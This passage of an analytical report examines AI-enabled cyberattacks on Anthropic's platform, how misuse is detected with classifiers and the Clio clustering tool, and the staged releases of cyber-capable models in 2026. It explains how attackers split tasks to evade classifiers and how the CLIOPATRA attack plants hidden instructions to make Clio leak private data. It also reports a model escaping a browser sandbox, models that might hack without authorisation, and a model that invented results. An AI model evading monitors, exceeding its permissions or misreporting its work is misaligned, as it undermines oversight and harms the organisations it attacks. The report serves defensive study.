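The best evidence on what was new comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which compares the espionage group with other hackers on Anthropic's platform. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

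Every action fitted an existing category in the catalogue. The espionage group had used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several accounts that Anthropic considered low-risk had used more. The group stood out because its agent joined known techniques into one operation and chose many of the steps itself, which the catalogue had no category for.

A tester who checked each ability separately could easily have missed the danger, as with combinations of safe models. Here, though, the attackers could give every part of the task to the same model.

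Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score out of 100. The espionage group scored 100, and the share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score depends on ratings by Anthropic's own classifiers and investigators, and using agentic tools adds extra points. The sample included only accounts that Anthropic had caught and knew a good deal about, so it is better evidence of what those hackers were doing than of how common such attacks are.

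### What outsiders could check

The November report gave outsiders very little to check. It named no victims, published no technical indicators and did not explain how Anthropic had traced the group to China. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the lack of indicators and argued that existing defences should already detect open-source tools. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else.

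The complaint about indicators is strong, because without them other organisations can't search their own records for signs of the same attackers. Anthropic said it had shared information privately with those affected, which helped them but did not let anyone else test its account. Tentler's doubt is harder to assess. Anthropic acknowledged that the model invented results and that only a handful of intrusions succeeded, so its report did not describe a model that worked smoothly.

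The figure of 80% to 90% also depends on what one counts. Anthropic based it on the number and speed of requests and on patterns of activity. In the report's two worked examples, the human share was between about 1% and 14% of the hours, but humans made a much larger share of the most important decisions. Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so its data would not include any time the attackers spent planning or checking results elsewhere.

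Anthropic's descriptions of the extortion campaign also give very different impressions of how autonomous Claude was. OODA Loop reported that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge in August that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November Anthropic wrote that humans in that case had been "very much still in the loop". Both statements could be true if Claude carried out each step under the criminal's direction.

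Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its models are capable, and the November report recommends using AI for defence. But Anthropic also admitted that attackers had persuaded Claude to hack real organisations, which reflects badly on its safeguards. The broad account is credible, though the exact share of the work done by the model is much less certain.

### Why one classifier is not enough

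Monitoring usually begins with a classifier that checks every exchange. As with OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 text, most of its alarms can be false because what it looks for is rare.

Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day and 100 of them are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 95 malicious conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,050 is correct. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing one day's flags would take nearly 2,100 people working eight hours each.

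A slower and more capable model can read the flagged conversations first. Suppose it keeps 90% of the malicious ones and 1% of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Malicious conversations left | Harmless conversations left | Share that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| After the classifier | 95 | About 100,000 | 0.09% |
| After the second model | About 86 | About 1,000 | 8% |

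About 23 people could now do the review. The second model misses nine or ten malicious conversations, but without it the reviewers could not get through the list. The second model needs to make different mistakes from the classifier. If both mislabel authorised security testing as an attack, the second model will pass most of those false alarms on to the reviewers.

#### Linking conversations and accounts

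A provider can also look for accounts that set off several alarms. Suppose that every account has ten conversations a day, so there are 10 million accounts, and that ten of these are responsible for all 100 malicious conversations. The provider investigates any account with at least three flags. If false alarms are independent, the chance that a harmless account reaches three is approximately

120 × 0.001³ = 0.00000012,

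where 120 is the number of ways to choose three conversations out of ten. This comes to about one harmless account in the whole service, while practically all ten malicious accounts will qualify.

In practice, however, false alarms are not independent, because a professional security tester may set off the same alarm all day. If one account in 10,000 belongs to such a tester, the provider will have about 1,000 harmless accounts to investigate.

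Attackers can also make their activity harder to detect and link. If splitting a task into innocent-looking pieces cuts the classifier's catch rate from 95% to 20%, a malicious account with ten conversations has only a 32% chance of getting three flags. If the attacker opens a new account for each conversation, no account will get three. Providers therefore look for other connections between accounts, such as shared internet addresses, identical prompts and the proxy services used to hide locations.

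### Clio: grouping conversations by theme

Anthropic built Clio to look for harms that the designers of its classifiers had not thought of. It groups similar conversations and shows analysts what the groups contain. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
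2. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the descriptions into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each one to the nearest of several central points, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats.
4. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary.
5. The software arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can explore.

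An analyst might notice a group whose title suggests mass-produced spam, for instance, without having known to search for it.

To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio's groups matched the correct broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. That 5% implies about 20 categories, with nearly 1,000 conversations each if they were equal in size. The test is therefore good evidence that Clio can recover common topics, but little evidence about whether it can find a kind of misuse that appears only a few times.

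#### What Clio found

Clio revealed misuse that no single conversation would have shown. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation and removed them. Clio also exposed accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and others that were reselling access to Claude.

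Anthropic used Clio in October 2024, after releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer. It had tested this ability beforehand but recognised that it could not anticipate every risk. Analysts ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude had operated a computer, and used the results to improve safeguards and act against accounts that broke the rules. Staged release requires this kind of monitoring, but Anthropic did not publish how many new misuse methods it found.

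Clio can also reveal mistakes by classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a version of Claude score conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they seemed, then compared each group's average score with the share that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71. The classifiers often wrongly flagged job applications, harmless programming questions related to security, and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison would not reveal anything that both Claude and the classifiers had overlooked.

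#### Rare misuse

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. In the base-rate example, a random sample of a million conversations would contain only one malicious conversation on average, which is too few to form a pattern.

Clio would have a better chance if it examined only the 100,000 or so conversations that the classifier had flagged. The 95 malicious ones might then form a noticeable group, especially if they came from the same campaign. A run of that size cost only about $49 in 2024. But this approach could find new patterns only among conversations the classifier had flagged.

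### How investigators found other cases

Once a classifier, a group in Clio or an outside tip points to something suspicious, human investigators look for related accounts and decide whether to ban them. Anthropic does not ban people automatically based on Clio alone. The August 2025 report and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describe several ways its investigators found particular cases.

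| Case | How Anthropic found it | How far the misuse had gone |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean hackers opening accounts | Automated checks on new accounts | They had sent no prompts |
| A Russian-speaking developer of malware | Clio | Samples appeared on a public malware-scanning site within two hours of Claude writing the code |
| Chinese espionage in Vietnam | Ad hoc threat hunting | The campaign lasted nine months and apparently reached telecoms companies and government databases |
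| North Koreans holding remote jobs under false identities | Public reports, then private exchanges of information | They were already working for companies |
| A Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic | A tip from researchers who study the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation | A local radio station was broadcasting the material daily |
| Fake grassroots political posts in Kenya | A tip from OpenAI | The posts had not spread beyond the network itself |

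Three of these six cases began with information from outside Anthropic. The sample is small and Anthropic chose which cases to publish, but it suggests that even a provider with access to its users' conversations benefits from outside help. The North Korean hackers also used internet addresses and domains that other security companies had already identified in published reports.

The cases also show that a provider may have little time to respond. One group of criminals in the 2026 report went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A review the next morning would have been too late for that company, though it could still have protected the next victim. Anthropic has since added safeguards to its most capable models that block prohibited cyber activity as it happens. Defenders also make some of the riskier requests, and Anthropic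 handles these through a programme for verified security professionals.

### What the 2026 reports call new

The September 2026 report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says none of the hacking operations depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched systems, as attackers did before AI. But one person could now do more, and more kinds of people could carry out these attacks.

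The 2025 espionage group's method spread to ordinary criminals, political activists and other state-linked groups. Some built their own software to direct the agents, while others downloaded public frameworks for much the same purpose. In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and gained internal access to at least 14.

Several groups had also automated work that used to take skilled people a long time. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rewrite it until it went undetected. A Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, had agents search for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment, even while its members were away. One of its workflows found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Hackers have long searched for flaws and disguised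 malware, but doing so continuously with so few people is newer.

Criminals had also started stealing customers' API keys, the secret codes that let software use a paid AI service, and then selling the keys or using them for attacks. The victim paid for the computing, and the activity appeared under the victim's name in the provider's records.

Google's threat analysts had reported another new method in November 2025, malware that queries a language model as it runs to get commands or rewrite its own code. In 2026 both Google and Anthropic published findings on unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its own model on large numbers of answers from another company's model. Anthropic attributed the largest such campaign it had measured to people affiliated with Alibaba, who used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Distillation requires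 a very large number of answers, which gives the provider more to detect.

Several of Anthropic's cases were influence operations that used invented personas, like the one in OpenAI's June 2026 report. Anthropic found that most of this content attracted little or no genuine attention. The exceptions mostly involved state media, which already had an audience. AI made the material cheaper to produce, but the operations still needed a way to reach people.

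One fraud in the September report was almost impossible to recognise from a single conversation. A company based in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as human users. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 artificial personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play service, and no single conversation showed how the company made money from the deception. A provider would have to connect many accounts, or learn about the apps elsewhere, to recognise the fraud.

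Like OpenAI's threat reports, the September report doesn't show how common each kind of misuse is. Anthropic says the cases are its most notable and novel, not typical misuse. Anthropic also didn't publish how long each detection method usually takes, though it could estimate this for many of them.

### What a provider cannot see

#### Conversations it does not keep

Some business customers have agreements that the provider won't store their conversations. A classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but investigators can't read it later or connect it with other requests.

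In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform serving dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform had used a service with no data retention to hide its users' requests, but its developers had also used ordinary accounts, which gave investigators more evidence. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator returned within days.

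Keeping data longer makes investigations easier. Anthropic keeps data on the use of Claude Fable 5 for 30 days. But stored conversations can leak, governments can demand them, and businesses have legitimate reasons to keep their work confidential.

#### Work on other systems

If Claude refused a request from the virus researchers, their platform could send it to a competitor's model. The dating company used Claude for conversations, another provider's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third to make profile pictures. Each provider saw only part of the operation, much as in the experiments on combined models. Providers can exchange information about cases they already suspect, but they can't routinely pool everyone's conversations without creating a much bigger privacy problem.

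Stolen API keys create the opposite problem, because they mix an attacker's activity with a legitimate customer's. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and rotated among them to blend in. Banning such an account also cuts off the customer whose key was stolen.

A provider also cannot undo work that a user has already finished. A consultant who apparently worked with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so banning the consultant stopped further development with Claude but did not affect the surveillance. Providers may never notice someone who uses an open-weight model from the start.

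### What monitoring costs in privacy

AI Dungeon's players objected when staff read their private stories, and Clio was partly an attempt to avoid that. It leaves private details out of its descriptions, discards groups that are too small, and has a model check each summary before analysts see it. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final summaries.

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, however, it turns off the minimum group size and the final check, because it needs to find the people responsible. A small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts and read flagged conversations. This seems unavoidable if a provider wants to ban anyone, but it means Clio's strongest privacy protections apply to research and not to enforcement.

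Those protections have weaknesses. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio containing artificial medical conversations mixed with real public ones. Their simulated attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the person's disease. The attacker submitted conversations designed to be grouped with the target's, with hidden instructions that made Clio's summary reveal private details.

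The attacker recovered the person's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the answers were almost always right. The minimum group size did not help, because the attacker supplied the other members of the group. Clio's automated privacy check also missed serious leaks.

The attack would be harder on the real service. If Anthropic analysed a random 1% of conversations, each conversation would have a 1% chance of being included, and the attacker would need to submit about 100 times as many to get the same number into the sample. The attack also worked on fewer people, on average, when Clio analysed more conversations. The attacker would also need to see the summaries, but Anthropic has published some of them.

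Anthropic accepted that this kind of attack was a risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 it announced a pilot programme that lets outside researchers study data from Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Auditors it hired reported that they could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider that an outside researcher, or somebody who knows one, could plant conversations before a study. The criticism is reasonable, because the pilot gives more people the motive and knowledge to try this.

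They argue that only a formal guarantee would be enough. The best-known kind, differential privacy, limits how much any one person's data can change the published result. This would work well for research summaries, although Tamkin and colleagues say it is difficult to apply to detailed text. But it would be a poor fit for finding rare misuse, because a system that hides each person's effect on the result also hides a lone attacker.

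### When companies must report incidents

Anthropic chose to publish both 2025 campaigns, but the law now requires some incidents to be reported to governments. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must tell the European Commission's AI Office about serious incidents without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report:

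- two days for disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

Anthropic needed ten days to map the espionage campaign, so a company following the five-day deadline might have to report a similar case before it knew how many victims there were. Reporting early is sensible, because other organisations may still be able to protect themselves, and the company can correct the details later.

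California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But for misuse, the law mainly covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Nothing Anthropic published suggests that either of the 2025 campaigns came close to that threshold, so a developer would probably not have to report a similar campaign to California today.

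Neither law can make a company report an incident it has not detected. A company that monitors its models less carefully will therefore have fewer incidents to report, unless regulators also examine how well companies monitor.

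## Release to vetted users first: the restricted models of 2026

A provider that relies on monitoring usually learns of misuse after it has begun, which may be too late when one user can attack dozens of organisations. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each held back a model, or some of its abilities, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and gave access first to a small number of approved users. OpenAI had staged the release of GPT-2 by model size, but the 2026 releases were staged by who could use the strongest model, or what they could use it for.

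### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026. It did not release the model to the public because it thought the model's skill at cybersecurity made that too dangerous. Instead, it started Project Glasswing, which let about 50 organisations use the model to look for flaws in their own software. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. Anthropic also committed $100 million in credits for using the model, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic announces Project Glasswing, powered by its new frontier model*.

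Defenders got access first because a model that finds flaws for a company to fix can also find them for a criminal to exploit. If both start on the same day, the criminal needs only one unfixed flaw, while the company has to find the flaw, write a patch (a correction to the software) and get its customers to install it. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported the decision to give the software industry time to prepare.

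By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

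Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Outside security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real and 62% deserved the high or critical rating. If the 62% rate holds for the rest, the scan found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

On 2 June Anthropic began extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic still lacked safeguards good enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that had them. The following week it released Claude Fable 5, which it presented as a safer version of Mythos, but withdrew it three days later.

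### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity on the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The full text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Federal agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary process for models with advanced cyber abilities. It has three parts:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of a classified benchmark, whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
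2. The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before the vetted stage begins, although O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, describes them as a review before public release. The order sets no length for the vetted stage. A developer that used all 30 days and then ran a two-week preview would release the model publicly about six weeks after first giving the government access.

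The order also expressly denies agencies any authority to require a licence or approval for releasing a model. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, officials had earlier considered a 90-day review. The same analysis suggests taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that declines risks damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny on national security grounds.

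### GPT-5.6 Sol and its approved customers

OpenAI ran into this problem before the agencies had finished designing the process. That spring, it had offered a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to defenders of critical infrastructure, according to Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense*. In June it planned to release its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, much more widely. According to Techopedia, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly called Sam Altman to warn him against releasing it publicly without prior approval.

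On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to about 20 customers instead. Altman had told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). The Next Web (2026) called the model the first frontier model that an American company had launched under a government-managed access list. The same day, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

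OpenAI complied but objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office that tests models, then ran additional tests, and the Commerce Department approved the public launch. The Decoder noted that binding standards for such releases still did not exist. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

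### The restrictions of the autumn

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-6 Astra by function. It concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its safety framework. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI reports that in one assessment, Astra broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer.

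OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, then released the model to the public on 3 September. It limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It did not say when, or whether, everyone else would get these abilities.

Google released Gemini 4 Argon to different groups of users in stages. On 30 September it gave the model to a very limited group of testers working on cyber defence. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, reported that Google would widen access once it was convinced that the model was robust enough. Kanchwala (2026), in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, reported that paying API customers and subscribers to Google's most expensive plan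 would be next. On 13 October Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

Anthropic's latest restriction excludes all outside customers. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was holding back its newest model for six more weeks because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of the model, partly because the model might take unauthorised actions such as hacking. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend the delay in January. Anthropic now gives outside evaluators, including the testing organisations METR and SecureBio, similar access to its models to what employees have.

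| Model | First users | Length of the restriction | What changed before wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations from 7 April, with about 150 more joining from June | About nine weeks until the release of Fable 5 | Anthropic released a different version with more safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 customers from 26 June | 13 days | A government office ran more tests and the Commerce Department approved the launch |
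| GPT-6 Astra, for advanced cyber work | A small group of testers, then Daybreak Blue | No end date | OpenAI released the rest of the model on 3 September with stronger safeguards |
| Gemini 4 Argon | A limited group of cyber defenders from 30 September | 13 days | Google's condition was that the model be robust enough |
| Anthropic's unreleased model | Some employees and outside evaluators | At least six weeks from 30 November | Anthropic plans to improve its misuse classifiers |

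### Time for defenders

A restricted release can give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get a similar model, and it can let the developer learn how people will use or misuse the model. To give defenders time, the developer needs to include users who own important software and make the stage long enough for them to repair it. A developer that wants to learn about use and misuse needs users who resemble the public, and it can end the stage as soon as it has learned enough from them.

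Glasswing provides good evidence that early access helps defenders who can fix their own code. Mozilla's 271 repairs are the clearest example, and the security company Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many patches as usual into one release. Each repair also protects everyone who installs the new version, whether or not they have access to the model.

The open-source projects were much slower. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. It had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported. The 14% is probably too low, because Anthropic may have missed unannounced patches, and many of the reports were recent. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Finding more flaws does little for security if nobody has time to fix them, and the next capable model could find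 those that remain.

On average, a serious flaw that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 Sol and Argon each lasted 13 days, so even a flaw that a partner reported on the first day would typically still have been unpatched on the last. Users then have to install the patch, which can take much longer. Neither restricted period was long enough to help defenders much by itself, although some had already had access to Mythos Preview.

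The useful length of a stage also depends on competitors, as it did with GPT-2. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. Later that month, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits. OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, about three months after Glasswing began. The prediction may still have been reasonable, because it was about many companies and Sol had safeguards. But defenders who planned on at least six months before the public had such a model got much less time.

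Part of the executive order addresses the shortage of people to fix software flaws. The Treasury and other agencies must set up a clearinghouse, in voluntary collaboration with the industry, to coordinate searches for flaws, check the results and distribute patches. Agencies must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools. If these measures work, they could help defenders more than a few extra weeks of restriction would.

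### What the developers learned

Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Breakthrough* reported that Anthropic planned from the start to use Mythos Preview to develop safeguards for later models. It would then test new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model. This order is sensible because the safeguards are tested in public use before the most dangerous model is released. Ordinary users reveal how often the safeguards block harmless work, and people who try to get around them expose weaknesses. But skilled attackers have less to gain from the weaker model, so they may not try as hard.

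OpenAI was more specific about what it wanted to learn from the preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was whether customers could still do their normal work with its safeguards in place. It expected the safeguards to block or delay some legitimate requests, especially in security work, where attack and defence can look alike at first. It planned to use customers' feedback to reduce unnecessary blocks before the wider release. Expert red-teaming also continued during the preview.

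By the general release, members of OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders had to log in with hardware passkeys (physical devices that prove who they are) to keep access to the company's most cyber-focused models. OpenAI was taking further steps to keep out high-risk organisations and countries, according to IT Brief UK. These changes make vetted access harder to steal or abuse, but OpenAI may have planned them before the preview began.

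A company can also learn from its own staff's use of a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI first restricted Astra's use inside the company, then made it more widely available there as a coding agent. This experience shaped the safeguards for the public version, including a system that monitors the model for unauthorised actions and can stop them. Because the danger in this case was the model's own behaviour, honest employees can reveal it as well as other users can.

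A developer can answer some questions without a live stage. Before the preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations with the new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) forecasts that the share of answers with prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. To detect such a small difference reliably in live use, OpenAI would have needed roughly 235,000 answers from each model, and 20 businesses would probably not have asked for much of this material. The replay was therefore a much better way to measure this known problem than the preview.

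Anthropic's two updates on Glasswing describe thousands of flaws in other people's software but no new way to misuse the model. OpenAI's account of the Astra launch attributes the improvements to testing and use by the company's own staff, and mentions no discovery by an approved customer. This is unsurprising given how the companies chose their users.

### What a limited stage can reveal

By the formula for rare discoveries, a release stage of k uses has about a 37% chance of missing a method of misuse that turns up, on average, once in every k uses. If the method is ten times rarer, the chance of missing it is about 90%.

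The stages of 2026 may not have been small by this measure. If 20 customers each had 500 employees who made eight requests a day, they would make just over a million requests in 13 days. A bigger problem is that approved users have little reason to attempt crimes. Their employers have contracts to protect, and the provider, and sometimes the government, knows who the users are.

The table shows, with invented rates, how much this matters in a release stage of a million uses. In the last row, approved users attempt the misuse a thousandth as often as the public does.

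| Problem | Chance per use | Expected cases | Chance of no cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safeguard blocks legitimate work | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | Practically zero |
| The model fails by accident, for example by deleting a file | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| Misuse, if the users behave like the public | 1 in a million | 1 | 37% |
| Misuse, with approved users | 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 99.9% |

If approved users use a model a million times without an accidental failure, the true failure rate among such users is probably below one in 330,000, by the rule of three. But the absence of misuse in those million uses is almost no evidence about whether the public would misuse the model. Suppose the developer initially thought there was a 50% chance that there existed a method of misuse that would appear about once in every million public uses. If the million uses came from people who behaved like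 the public, and the developer noticed every case of misuse, seeing none would reduce that probability to 27%. With approved users, it would stay just under 50%. If the users behaved like the public but the developer noticed only one case in ten, it would fall only to about 48%.

The evidence about accidents and false alarms is also limited, because it applies only to people whose work resembles that of the preview's users. A cyber classifier will probably interrupt security companies in a preview more often than it would interrupt the average user, and the preview may never show that it also interrupts students or accountants. This matters for Astra because OpenAI warned that the model's safeguards might stop long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to security.

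According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the approved organisations could also use versions of GPT-5.6 with relaxed safeguards. Defenders need these versions, but using them can't show how well the safeguards on the public version work.

A developer that wants to discover misuse could add another stage, in which it gives access to randomly chosen ordinary users and monitors them closely. If one person in 10,000 wants to do a particular harm, a random group of 30,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one such person. The developer would still have to notice what that person did and be able to stop it in time. This approach would suit fraud or spam better than attacks on hospitals, where the first success could be a disaster.

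### Whether a stage adds anything to good testing

Sceptics of staged release have a good argument about closed models. A narrow first release seems to add little if the developer tests the model thoroughly, leaves a margin for error, makes its safeguards hard to jailbreak and monitors use well. It is even less necessary if the new model is only slightly more capable than existing models, since attackers gain little from the upgrade. The argument is weaker for open-weight models, because a developer can't fix or withdraw them after release.

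None of the three developers could rely on these conditions in 2026. Anthropic wrote in May that no company had safeguards strong enough for models like Mythos Preview, and in November it found that its own misuse classifiers fell below the standard it wanted. The improvements were also not always small, as Mozilla's results with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 show. When safeguards are too weak and improvements may be large, a limited release can prevent misuse even if it reveals none, because most potential attackers don't have access.

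The sceptics' point becomes stronger as safeguards improve. With Astra, OpenAI gave the public most of the model's abilities and reserved the riskiest for approved defenders. If the safeguards hold, defenders keep their advantage without making the public wait. But the restriction on cyber abilities may fail for everyone at once if someone finds a universal jailbreak. A developer's choice between staging a release and permanently restricting some functions therefore depends mainly on how much it trusts its safeguards.

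### Favoured access and government discretion

Vetted access gives the chosen organisations an advantage over everyone else. Several of Glasswing's first partners were among the largest technology companies, and they could secure their products months before smaller competitors could. There is a good reason to start with these companies, because billions of people use their software and benefit when it becomes safer. But this does not help a small company with flaws in software it wrote for itself. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will need access to the most advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing had about 200 members after its expansion.

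Restrictions can also obstruct the defenders they are meant to help. OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra would prevent some legitimate security work (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*), but said the same abilities could make attackers more effective without adequate safeguards. That risk justifies some delay for defenders OpenAI hasn't yet vetted, but it also gives the company a duty to vet them quickly.

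Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected to the government's role in choosing OpenAI's customers. She complained that officials were deciding company by company who got the newest model: "No law. No process. No oversight." OpenAI had not named the customers, so outsiders could not judge whether the choices were fair.

The case for involving the government is that officials may have secret information about which systems attackers are targeting, and a company that chooses partners alone has a commercial reason to favour its best customers. The order also leaves developers free to decline, though this is less convincing if a cabinet secretary telephones the head of a company before a launch, as Lutnick reportedly did. Because the benchmark is classified, it is also hard for outsiders to check whether officials treat similar models alike. The agencies could answer much of Trahan's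 objection by publishing the criteria for choosing partners, a maximum length for the vetted stage and the reasons for any extension.

Restricting customers' access also doesn't limit the developer's own use of a model. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. OpenAI and Anthropic have both limited their employees' use of a model, but each company decided for itself when to do so and how strict to be.

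## Claude Fable 5: a public release recalled after three days

A developer can limit a dangerous model to vetted users, but if it offers the model to everyone, it has to rely on safeguards. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Both products use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. The public version had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied, while the partners' version had fewer so that they could use it for defensive work. Anthropic withdrew both versions three days after release because of an order from the US government, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

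### Testing before the launch

In the weeks before the release, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours red-teaming Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published on 12 June, says that none of them found a universal jailbreak. VKTR reported that an external bug bounty also produced none in more than 1,000 hours.

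By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours of testing is consistent with a true rate as high as one per 333 hours. A thousand members of the public trying for an hour each would put in three times that many hours. Anthropic claimed no more than the tests could support, saying at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

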